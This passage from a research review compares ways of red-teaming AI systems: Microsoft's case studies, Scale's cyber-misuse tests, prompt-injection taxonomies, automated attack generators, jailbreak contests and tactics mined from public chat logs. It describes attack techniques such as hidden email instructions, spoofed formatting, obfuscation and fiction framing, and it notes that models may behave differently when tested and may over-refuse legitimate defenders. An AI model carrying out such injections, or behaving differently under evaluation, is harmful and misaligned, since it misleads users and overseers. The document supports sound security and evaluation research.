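A company that tests many finished products has more reason to consider the setting. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. It published its advice in January 2025 in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes every attack or failure in five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that allows the attack, and the impact. The table breaks down three of the paper's examples in this way.

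| Part | Email assistant | Chatbot | Video application |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A program that summarises a user's email | A general chatbot | An AI service that processes uploaded videos |
| Actor | A scammer | A person in distress | An attacker from outside |
| Techniques | Send an email with hidden instructions | Hold several long conversations | Scan the service and upload a specially made file |
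| Weakness | The model confuses the email's text with instructions | Poor safety training | An outdated video component |
| Impact | The user follows a malicious link | Harm to the user's mental health | Access to internal resources |

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the impact, even though it comes last in the table. Testers first ask what the system can do and where people will use it, then decide which harms could follow, and then work backwards to how an attacker could cause them. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need testing with encoded instructions. A model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model helping someone write stories. This approach should keep a team from spending weeks on an ingenious attack that would harm nobody. It still depends on the team thinking of the right harms, which Bullwinkel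 and colleagues admit is often difficult.

The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a model to give harmful content to someone who stumbled on it than to give the same content to someone who worked to get it. To test an image generator for gender bias, they wrote prompts describing people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and counted the men and women in the pictures.

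Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Green Shielding* that worst-case attacks reveal little about everyday failures, since most people who use a model aren't attacking it. They gave several models medical questions written by patients, then the same questions reworded in neutral clinical language. With the neutral versions, the models' lists of possible diagnoses were shorter and more plausible, but missed more of the likely and the dangerous conditions. A tester who writes like a doctor may therefore see different failures from the ones patients see.

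Simple attacks worked in several of Microsoft's cases. One model that could read images usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put the instructions on top of a picture. In another operation, the testers combined several handwritten prompts, which required no gradients, to discover a product's internal functions, make it write a program that used them, and extract private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritising simple techniques and attacks on the whole system, because real attackers are more likely to try them.

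The flaw in the video application came from an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, and had nothing to do with AI. A malicious file could make the service send requests inside the company's network. Microsoft's remedy was to update FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Testers who knew only about language models would probably have missed the flaw.

The team's skills and tools also affect what it can test. Bullwinkel and colleagues say a language model can reliably recognise hate speech in a reply but not judge specialised answers on medicine or weapons, so they call in experts for those. They also built PyRIT, a free program that supplies prompts, varies them and runs several known kinds of attack automatically, so the team can test far more than it could by hand. Attacks already in the program are much easier to try than any others, so a busy team could favour them.

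The five case studies support the advice to look beyond the model. They are weaker evidence of how often simple attacks work, because Microsoft chose which cases to publish. Its own staff also carried out the attacks, so the cases can't show what criminals would have tried.

### Product tests and general tests

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues want researchers as well as companies to work this way. All were at Scale AI, which sells red teaming. They distinguish between a model, a product that puts the model to some use, and a system that includes the product and its users, monitoring and staff.

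One argument is that whether a model's output is harmful depends on how the model is used. A model that helps novelists may need to write about crime and sex, while one that teaches children maths does not. On this view, testers should work from a written specification of what the product must not do, and know in advance what counts as a breach. If no specification exists, they should infer a plausible one.

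The next step is to give the tester roughly the powers of a real attacker. A tester playing someone who attacks a company's model over the internet should get a limited number of tries, because the company can ban a real attacker's account. Someone who has downloaded a model can usually remove its safeguards with a little further training, so a test of that kind of attack that allows only prompts is unrealistic. Wang and colleagues also prefer long conversations to single messages, partly because filters now catch many single-message attacks and partly because models that resist those attacks often fail later in a conversation.

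Finally, they argue that a harmful reply doesn't always mean the system has failed. If a fraudster needs a hundred replies and the company bans him after three, it has prevented most of the damage. Refusing the first request matters most when a single answer could be catastrophic. For other harms, the red team should also test whether it can get past the monitoring.

This position paper offers no experiment showing that scopes drawn up this way predict real attacks better. Wang and colleagues ask testers to estimate how much their own skills, resources and motivation differ from an attacker's. They also warn that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

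General tests of the model are also worth keeping. The company that sells a product sets its specification, so a company with a lax specification can easily pass its own test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers studying how AI might affect society need a definition of harm that doesn't depend on the developer, even though people will disagree about it. They also tell testers to look for harms that the specification left out.

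General tests also let a buyer or researcher compare several models by giving them the same prompts, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues value benchmarks. That comparison is hard to make with tests designed for one product. Thousands of products may also use the same model, and its developer will never see many of them. A jailbreak that works on the model itself may work on many of these products, so it makes sense to look for it once, before release.

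The product test is still better for predicting attacks on an email assistant, because a test of the model alone leaves out the inbox and whatever the assistant can do with it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes widening the scope further, to include how an organisation develops its products and the incentives of its staff. That suggestion should be taken seriously, because no product test would have revealed that the boss wanted the defenders to win.

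### A test of cyber misuse, step by step

On 24 November 2026, Scale published *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), which describes how the company scopes its testing for AI laboratories, businesses and public bodies. Scale has a commercial interest in persuading readers that such testing is necessary, but the account is unusually clear about the order in which it makes decisions.

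Scale first decided what would count as a failure. Defenders and attackers use the same tools. For example, a port scanner finds open entry points to a network, whether the person running it wants to close them or break in. Most people who ask AI models for this kind of help are developers, students and defenders, so Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

The next step was to classify what to test. The classification has eight kinds of attacker capability, from scouting a target to stealing data, and twenty tactics for getting a model to cooperate, which make 160 combinations. Scale's 1,849 prompts would provide fewer than twelve per combination if spread evenly, so even a test of this size can examine each one only briefly.

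The scoring rules were also set before testing began. A grader first rates how harmful the request is without seeing the reply, because a harmless answer can make a bad request look innocent. The grader then rates how much the reply helped by asking what the user would still have to supply. Together, the two ratings determine the finding's severity. A reply that contains a working scanner for software flaws is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user had named a target.

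Scale ran the 1,849 prompts, all single messages written by people, on six models in September 2026. A language model judged the replies and recorded a violation whenever one was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. A model whose weights anyone can download did worst, with violations on 44 percent of the prompts. The leading closed models all stayed under 16 percent, and the best two under 1 percent. Oathout and colleagues argue from this that an overcautious closed model deprives defenders of help while attackers go to a more permissive one.

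The test doesn't follow all of their own advice. They recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. The test is a set of single messages, so it can do neither, and it can't test for the chaining of steps that distinguished the most dangerous accounts Anthropic banned. The 44 percent is a share of the prompts Scale chose to write, so it doesn't estimate how often real attackers get help.

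Scale Labs also studied the opposite failure, in which models refuse legitimate requests from defenders. It measured how often this happened in 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students protect computer networks. A sanctioned contest can supply such requests openly, but real requests from criminals are much harder to collect, so testers usually have to invent them.

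The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model, sets a different scope for the same subject. It lists five tests of cyber capability, among them ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and trials by the UK AI Security Institute on a cyber range, which is a practice network for attacks. These tests mainly measure what the model can do, whereas Scale's prompts measure whether it complies with requests. The card reports that Opus 5 finds software flaws better than its predecessor Opus 4.8 but is far behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Scale's score could not show that difference, because a model can comply with a request and still do the task badly. A capable model may also be fairly safe if nobody can get past its safeguards. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic also reports attacks on the safeguards by its own and outside testers.

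OpenAI gives more space to safeguards in the summary of its card for GPT-6 Astra. The summary lists jailbreak tests by internal and external teams, new automated attacks, and repeats of jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the figure can't be compared with Scale's because the two companies used different prompts and rules. The laboratories also don't agree on how severe a given jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale because no accepted one exists.

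Repeating old jailbreaks is a sensible way to check that a repaired flaw stays repaired. However, the jailbreaks that OpenAI describes came from its earlier testing, so they would not include any kind of attack that its testers had always overlooked.

A company's own account can't show whether it chose the right things to test. To find out, someone would have to take a dated scope, such as Scale's eight capabilities and twenty tactics, sort later attacks into its classes, and count those that fit none. Nobody can do this when a model is released. Misuse reports could later supply some of the attacks, but detection bias would distort the count.

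## Experiments that compare ways of generating attacks

Researchers can compare a test plan with other test plans, though not with attacks that haven't happened yet. In a controlled comparison, they use several methods to attack the same systems with the same goals, and they judge success by the same rule. If one method then produces a kind of attack that another misses, the difference comes from the methods. Researchers first have to decide what makes two attacks different in kind, because a reworded old attack shouldn't count as a new finding.

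### Sorting attacks by how they are built

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) proposes a classification of prompt injections called PIAtlas. It sorts attacks by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of the attacker's goal or whether the text arrives in an email or on a web page. Each of its six classes covers one thing an attacker can change while still asking for the same action. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

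Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets to see which classes people test, and had a language model label 8,663 of them. The model's labels agreed closely with the first author's on a sample of 300. Of the labelled templates, 4,663 come from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people sent emails to a simulated assistant with several defences and revised the attacks that failed. The table gives the share of templates in each class, and a template can belong to several classes.

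| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason for complying | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation in which the model acts | 14% | 4% |
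| Output coercion | The form the reply must take | 8% | 12% |

The benchmarks researchers most often use to test defences for agents cover fewer classes of attack than the thirteen do together. InjecAgent and ASB cover two of the six classes, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. None of these four contains scenario framing. A defence could therefore get a perfect score on InjecAgent without being tested against the other four classes.

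The contest entrants relied far more on obfuscation, probably because they faced filters, and disguising an instruction helps only if something is checking for it. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks measure a different mix of attacks from the one people use against a defended system. However, their contest sample includes failed attacks, and only about 2 percent of the distinct entries in this contest and a similar one succeeded, so the contest column mainly shows what people tried, not necessarily what worked.

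### Many techniques or many successes

Damianakis and Psounis also built AutoPI, the automated attacker discussed earlier, to generate attacks from this classification. AutoPI works on one scenario at a time, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's harmful goal. In one scenario, the user wants the assistant to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the attacker wants it to send that colleague a phishing link.

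AutoPI can begin with a ready-made attack, called the seed. In the *explore* phase, a language model writes one attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques in the version of the classification that AutoPI uses. In the *exploit* phase, the model rewrites failed attacks in the same style. Before each rewrite, the same model, acting as a judge, reads what the assistant did and gives a reason for the failure. In the phishing example, an attack from the structural-spoofing class worked on the seventh attempt.

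The broad and narrow strategies combine the phases differently. The broad strategy tries the seed, then all 132 sub-techniques, then three rewrites of each failure, for at most 529 attempts per scenario. The narrow strategy only rewrites the seed, up to 600 times.

Damianakis and Psounis tested both on AgentDojo, which has 949 scenarios set in a simulated bank, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an office. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. They also ran three rival attackers. Climbing the Hill is a language model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly tough targets. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance. AutoDojo needs no preparation, but it doesn't support the office scenarios, which are the hardest and make up more than half of the benchmark. The success rates are per scenario.

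| Attacker | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Success without the office | Success on all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, broad | 31 | 73.6% | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, narrow | 20 | 86.9% | 68.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 81.7% | 57.3% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 62.2% | not run |

Each attacker was allotted roughly the same computing power in the comparison of success rates, but AutoDojo used about three times its share. For the technique counts, the rivals were run for longer.

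The narrow strategy succeeded more often than the broad one but used fewer techniques. Ninety-nine percent of its successes kept a technique from the seed, and it found no new technique after the hundredth attempt. The broad strategy found 24 techniques in its first hundred attempts and seven more after that. Climbing the Hill, which had the highest success rate, was even more repetitive. More than 99 percent of its successes used the same social-engineering technique.

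The two AutoPI strategies together broke 70.6 percent of all scenarios, only 2.4 points more than the narrow strategy alone. A developer who wants to know which tasks are unsafe would therefore learn almost as much from the narrow strategy. The broad strategy is more useful for deciding what to fix, because attackers can switch techniques if the developer blocks the ones in the seed, and a narrow test gives little idea of how many others work.

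The narrow strategy also needs a good seed. AgentDojo supplies one written for its own scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis reused that seed on IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios from the more recent of the two Gray Swan contests, and it succeeded in none of them. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, the narrow strategy of rewriting the seed succeeded in 12 scenarios and the broad strategy in 14.

Judging AutoPI by the classification it uses to write its attacks is somewhat circular. Damianakis and Psounis reduced this problem by labelling every successful attack from its text alone, whichever method produced it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since a method with more successes has more chances to show new techniques. With 98 successes each, the broad strategy covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the classification, PIMiner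 matched or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios, although AutoPI led on those that the seed couldn't break. AutoPI seems to find more kinds of attack, but its lead is smaller than 31 to 22.

Even the broad strategy missed three techniques that worked for another strategy. It stops at the first success in each scenario, so it may not have tried them.

The evidence for the trade-off also comes largely from one open model. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small commercial model, no attacker broke more than 6 of 97 scenarios, and the seed alone broke 4. Those numbers are too small to rank the methods.

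The warning from Damianakis and Psounis that their numbers don't estimate risk in real use applies to all of these figures.

### Counting vulnerabilities instead of techniques

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, reports a similar trade-off with a different design. The system first studies the target agent's tools and data sources and maps the routes by which outside text could lead to a harmful action. One component then explores untested routes, while another follows up promising ones. The researchers ran each component alone and then both together in simulated environments taken from AgentDojo.

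| Components | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only version had a higher success rate than the explore-only version but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities, so a company that looked only at success rate would choose the version that found fewer. Part of the difference in vulnerabilities found comes from the experiment's design, because the exploit-only version could work only on ideas from the initial study of the agent.

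A unique vulnerability here is a distinct combination of harm, method and the place where the attacker plants the text. If the same method works in an email and in a calendar entry, it counts twice. A system could therefore find many vulnerabilities with few methods, and the 81 vulnerabilities can't be compared with AutoPI's 31 techniques.

The choice of unit can also change which defence looks best. Of the three defences that He and colleagues tested, PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate most, by 10 percentage points in one set of environments and 8 in another. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8 percent of the unique vulnerabilities, while PI-Guard removed 12.5 percent. None of the three defences reduced the number of methods that worked.

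Three other automated attackers succeeded in less than 1 percent of tests in the same environments, but the comparison favours ASPIRE because it writes both the user's request and the hidden instruction, while the others had to use fixed requests. A real attacker can't choose what the victim asks. The vulnerabilities are still real, since someone who targets thousands of people might find a few who make a request that lets the attack work, but ASPIRE's success rate is a poor guide to the risk for any one victim.

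### Training on too few kinds of attack

Developers train models on the attacks that red teams find, so a narrow set of attacks can produce a narrow defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, University of Waterloo, 2026) reports a test of this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers generated extra training examples with RL-Hammer, an automated attacker that tends to settle on one pattern. The examples clustered around two templates, and after the model was trained on them, the success rate of one family of attacks not included in the training rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

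The training reduced the average success rate of all the fixed attacks left out of training from 33.3 to 19.6 percent. Against an attacker that adapted to the model, the rate fell from 57.5 to 40 percent. The model was therefore safer overall, though more vulnerable to one family of attacks. The share of ordinary tasks it completed also fell, from 61.9 to 49.5 percent. A rise of five points in one pilot on a small model is a reason to worry about narrow training, but it doesn't prove that such training usually backfires.

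The Waterloo group then rewarded the attacker for using strategies that its earlier attacks did not explain. They split the run into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, the success rate of another unseen attack family rose from 20 percent against the first defender to 25 percent against the last. With the reward, it fell from 50 to 20 percent. Most of that fall is due to the high starting rate, so the benefit is better judged by the final rates of 25 percent without the reward and 20 percent with it, which suggest a modest improvement.

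### People and software

Software wrote nearly all the attacks in these experiments, but people may think of different ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against attacks by both software and people. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

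Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, add markers or reminders to the text a model reads. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, compared with more than 95 percent for a search program that kept rewriting its attacks. Entrants in an online contest of over 500 people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. They eventually succeeded in every contest scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

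This is strong evidence that a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much safer than it is. It is weaker evidence about whether people or software are better at finding attacks, because Nasr and colleagues chose the software method they expected to work best against each defence, and a count of 265 successes can't be compared with a rate of 95 percent. They argue from earlier work that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks on language models. They also consider gradient methods unreliable for this purpose, because text can't change by tiny amounts as an image can.

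For defences that only change the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it. Attackers used obfuscation heavily in LLMail-Inject, but that contest also had filters that looked for suspicious text. Unlike a reminder in the prompt, such filters give an attacker a reason to disguise the text.

#### What contest prizes reward

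A contest's prizes also affect which attacks people submit. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the larger of the two Gray Swan contests, which drew 1.8 million attempts. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. It offered $171,800 in prizes for total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Entrants attacked agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. The organisers released 44 scenarios in four weekly waves. Software judged the entries first, and government experts handled appeals.

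A prize for the total number of successes encourages entrants to reuse whatever works. The organisers found groups of nearly identical attacks that each worked on at least five kinds of forbidden behaviour and at least two models. One attack, sent as a single message, succeeded on 58 percent of the behaviours against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Criminals also reuse attacks, although they get no reward for being first.

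Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct attacks in the chat. For forbidden actions such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent. A red team that only typed into the chat would have missed the more dangerous kind of attack.

Some of the most common successful strategies imitated the formatting of the system's own messages, which PIAtlas classifies as structural spoofing. LLMail-Inject entrants also used this class much more than benchmarks do. Because the two contests had different tasks and targets, this is fairly good evidence that benchmarks contain too few structural-spoofing attacks, at least for testing against determined humans.

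#### What students tried

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller exercise, with counts for each family of technique. In it, 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students worked in groups on assigned tasks, such as making the model show gender bias or reveal a secret word, and each had a two-hour session. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The table shows part of the results. A conversation that used several families is counted under each of them.

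| Family | Conversations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Misleading context built up in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| Ready-made triggers found by software | 51 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The students used impersonation and fiction most, in half of all conversations, but misleading context had a slightly higher success rate. Ready-made triggers had the highest. These were strings that software had discovered in earlier research and that worked on several models, so the students only had to paste them in. But the students used them in only 51 conversations, 12 of which succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent. Giarrusso and colleagues therefore provide only weak evidence that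 attacks found by software work better than the students' own.

The students and the LLMail-Inject entrants used very different techniques. About 10 percent of the students' conversations used obfuscation, compared with 69 percent of the contest templates. Half of the students' conversations used impersonation or fiction, while only 4 percent of the contest templates used scenario framing, the nearest class in PIAtlas. The two classifications don't match exactly. The tasks also differed, since the students talked directly to a chatbot and the contest entrants had to get an instruction past an email assistant's filters. Still, the gaps are too large to treat either group as representative of how people attack AI systems.

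### How the scoring rule changes the findings

Researchers have to define success before they can count successful attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on the judgment of whichever model assessed the replies.

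To measure the effect, Wan and colleagues sent AdvBench's 520 harmful requests to two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two attacks. GCG adds a string calculated from gradients, and the other attack disables the model's internal mechanism for refusing. Eight automated judges from the papers then scored the same replies. One judge searched for refusal phrases, three were trained classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions.

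The judges' estimates of GCG's success rate against a single model ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. The first author labelled all 1,040 GCG replies by hand and found success rates of 4.2 percent for Llama 2 and 5.0 percent for Llama 3. All eight judges agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the first author had labelled as successes.

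Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an obvious joke about a Tesla that runs on pizza and added that the story was false. The judge that looked for refusals counted this as a successful attack, but a person might well consider it harmless.

The choice of judge also affects which kinds of attack appear in the findings. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation. It missed 35 of the 48 successes, including 23 replies to requests for misinformation. It also flagged many replies in which Llama 3 had refused to help with bombs or other weapons, apparently because the refusals mentioned them. A red team that relied on this classifier would count those refusals as successful attacks and overlook real failures on misinformation.

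With this classifier, Llama 3 looked about twice as vulnerable as Llama 2 (7.7 against 3.5 percent). With the classifier supplied with HarmBench, Llama 3 looked less vulnerable (1.9 against 4.4 percent), though that difference could be chance. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 percent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3 percent if only 5s did.

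Large differences between methods are more reliable than small ones. Disabling refusals outperformed GCG by 58 to 91 points under all eight judges. Wan and colleagues used one person's labels as their reference, and another person would have labeled some cases differently, but that would be very unlikely to reverse such a large gap.

Tests of agents can avoid much of this problem, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. AgentDojo works this way. IPI Arena adds further conditions, mostly about whether the agent hid the harmful action from the user, and a language model judges many of them. An attack must meet every condition to count as a success. Both rules are reasonable, but if an agent makes a forbidden payment and tells the user about it, AgentDojo would count the attack as a success and IPI Arena might count it as a failure.

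### Testing the red-teaming services

A company without its own red team can use a ready-made service, which writes the attacks and sends them to the company's product. If the service finds nothing, the product may be secure, or the service may not be good enough. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how good four of these services are: Promptfoo, Dreadnode, DeepTeam and Microsoft's free program PyRIT.

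The researchers built 46 scenarios around 10 existing open-source applications, including a coding assistant, a shop, a bank assistant and a home-automation system. Each scenario specifies a rule the application must enforce, a way to break it, and what the attacker can reach, and the service decides the rest. In one shop scenario, the attacker plays a seller who wants a buyer's AI agent to email out the buyer's account details. The researchers kept the applications' real workflows and permissions but replaced some outside connections, for example by linking the trading application to a simulated market.

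Zhou and colleagues independently checked the successes that the services reported. In the shop scenario, a program checks the outgoing mail for real customer data, since an agent may report a leak that did not happen. The checks also help separate failed attacks from runs in which the attack never reached the agent or the program timed out.

The verified success rates ranged from 21.0 to 25.4 percent, so a buyer has little reason to prefer one service based on the overall rate. Together, the four services succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios. The remaining 28 may be secure, or they may need an attack that none of the services can produce. One way to tell would be to plant a known weakness in each application and see which services find it.

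GreyZone is closer to a real product than AgentDojo is, because an attack has to get through the application's own permissions. But the researchers chose the rules to break and used applications they could reset and inspect, so the results may not hold for a company's private systems.

### Stand-ins for real attackers

Every attacker in these studies stands in for a criminal. AutoPI works through a list that two researchers compiled, contest entrants want prizes, and the students had an assignment. Such studies can show that one method finds attacks another misses, but not which of the missed attacks criminals would use.

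As a small check, Damianakis and Psounis applied PIAtlas to thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. All thirteen used instruction manipulation and five used structural spoofing. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appeared in two. Only one used obfuscation, or two if documented variants count, compared with 69 percent of the LLMail-Inject templates. No incident combined more than three classes.

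In many of the incidents, the attack worked mainly because of how the text reached the system, for example in a part of a page that people don't see. AutoPI leaves this out even if it covers all 34 techniques, because the benchmark fixes where each attack goes.

Thirteen incidents are too few to estimate what attackers usually do, and they over-represent systems connected to tools. Disclosed incidents also don't always involve criminals; one of the thirteen is the researchers' demonstration of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. The incidents still give a reason to doubt that contest entrants choose attacks as real attackers would, but a better comparison would need a large sample of unsolicited attacks.

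## What logs of real conversations show

The largest public samples of unsolicited attacks come from two free chatbots whose operators published what people typed into them. Many users attempted such attacks.

### Who used the free chatbots

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that gave the public free access to ChatGPT from April 2023 through April 2024. In return, users agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. The dataset, also called WildChat, contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, most often in the United States, Russia and China. About three quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5, and the rest used GPT-4.

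*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) is a dataset of a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses, collected from April to August 2023. They took place on a website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or put the same question to two models side by side. Nearly half were with the site's default model, Vicuna-13B, an open model without safety training.

Neither collection is a random sample of chatbot users. Zhao and colleagues hosted their service on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so they think most of its users had some connection with computing. People also posted the link on Reddit. Users didn't need an account, and this anonymity may have attracted requests that people would not make under their own names. Zheng and colleagues say their users were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and a script appears to have sent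 some of the messages in bulk. A researcher probing Vicuna on that site is more like a volunteer red teamer than a customer. Both sites also told users that their conversations might become public, which would discourage anyone planning a serious crime.

The choice of model also affects which users appear in a log. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared how often users opened with harassment or hate, before the model had replied. With repeated messages excluded, the rate for the worst-treated model was still about fifteen times the rate for the best-treated one. For later messages the ratio was under seven. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from the users they attract, so an attack rate from one model's log may not hold for another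 model.

OpenAI's moderation filter, a program that scores text for harmfulness, flagged mostly sexual content. It classified 88.5 percent of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual, and 62 percent of the 54,427 conversations it flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its other categories were harassment, hate, violence and self-harm, with none for malware or fraud, so these figures don't measure how common those requests were. The logs also contain almost no evidence about indirect prompt injection, because these chatbots had no inbox or web browser through which a stranger could send them instructions.

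### Counting the tactics in a prompt

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes a way to extract jailbreak tactics from both logs. The researchers started with single-message conversations in which the moderation filter had flagged either the message or the reply. Many of these messages asked plainly for something objectionable, without trying to get round a safeguard. To remove them, the researchers sent each message to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and had another model judge the replies. They kept only messages that drew a harmful reply, reasoning that Tulu2 would refuse plain requests, so any message it answered probably contained a trick. This left 16,854 prompts from logs of about two million conversations.

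The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 tactics. They gave the list to GPT-4, which separated the plain request in each prompt from the tactics around it and defined any tactic not yet on the list. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, an average of 6.26 per prompt. Software then grouped similar definitions into 5,688 clusters. Earlier work had not systematically described some of the tactics, such as putting a content warning before the harmful text and passing the harm off as humour.

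The table compares the logs with jailbreaks people had shared online and with the output of PAIR, TAP and PAP, three methods in which a language model writes the attacks.

| Source | Prompts | Clusters of tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 2,526 | 5.49 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 3,903 | 6.93 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| Shared online | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
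| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.68 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 3.93 |

The logs yielded 5,688 clusters of tactics from 16,854 prompts, and PAIR yielded 162 from 400. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a larger set of prompts will contain more kinds of tactic even if both sets come from the same source. Dividing clusters by prompts gives 0.34 for the logs and 0.41 for PAIR, but this ratio tends to be lower for larger sets because new kinds turn up less often as a collection grows. A fair comparison would draw 400 prompts at random from the logs, count their clusters, and repeat this many times.

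The clusters may also be too fine. The two logs have 2,526 and 3,903 clusters separately and 5,688 together, so only about 740 can occur in both. Users of the two sites may have preferred different tactics, but many clusters could also be duplicates, created when GPT-4 described the same tactic in different ways.

The moderation filter might also never have been triggered by a politely worded jailbreak, even one that produced working malware, so such prompts would be missing from the data. Prompts that didn't work on Tulu2 were then removed. If prompts with more tactics work better, this step raised the average, and 6.26 overstates how many tactics people typically use. Comparing people with PAIR would require putting PAIR's prompts through the same two steps.

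The gap in tactics per prompt is still more informative than the gap in clusters, because a larger sample doesn't by itself raise an average. It suggests that the automated methods of the time combined fewer tactics than the more successful human prompts did. Newer attackers such as AutoPI work through long lists of techniques, so the gap may have closed.

The researchers also had a language model write new attacks by combining randomly chosen tactics from the logs with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Against GPT-4, these attacks succeeded on 79.9 percent of the requests, barely more than PAIR's 78.6 percent. But the method found a wider variety of successful attacks than PAIR. The researchers gave each method thirty tries per request, measured how often it found at least one, two, three, four or five different successful attacks, and averaged the five rates. The averages were 60.1 percent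 with tactics from the logs and 44.9 percent for PAIR.

### Are jailbreaks more complicated than ordinary talk?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six collections, almost 90 percent of them from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and used software to score the messages for toxicity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. The rest counted as normal. This produced 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 unsuccessful ones and more than 2.1 million normal conversations, from which the researchers drew a sample of 103,981.

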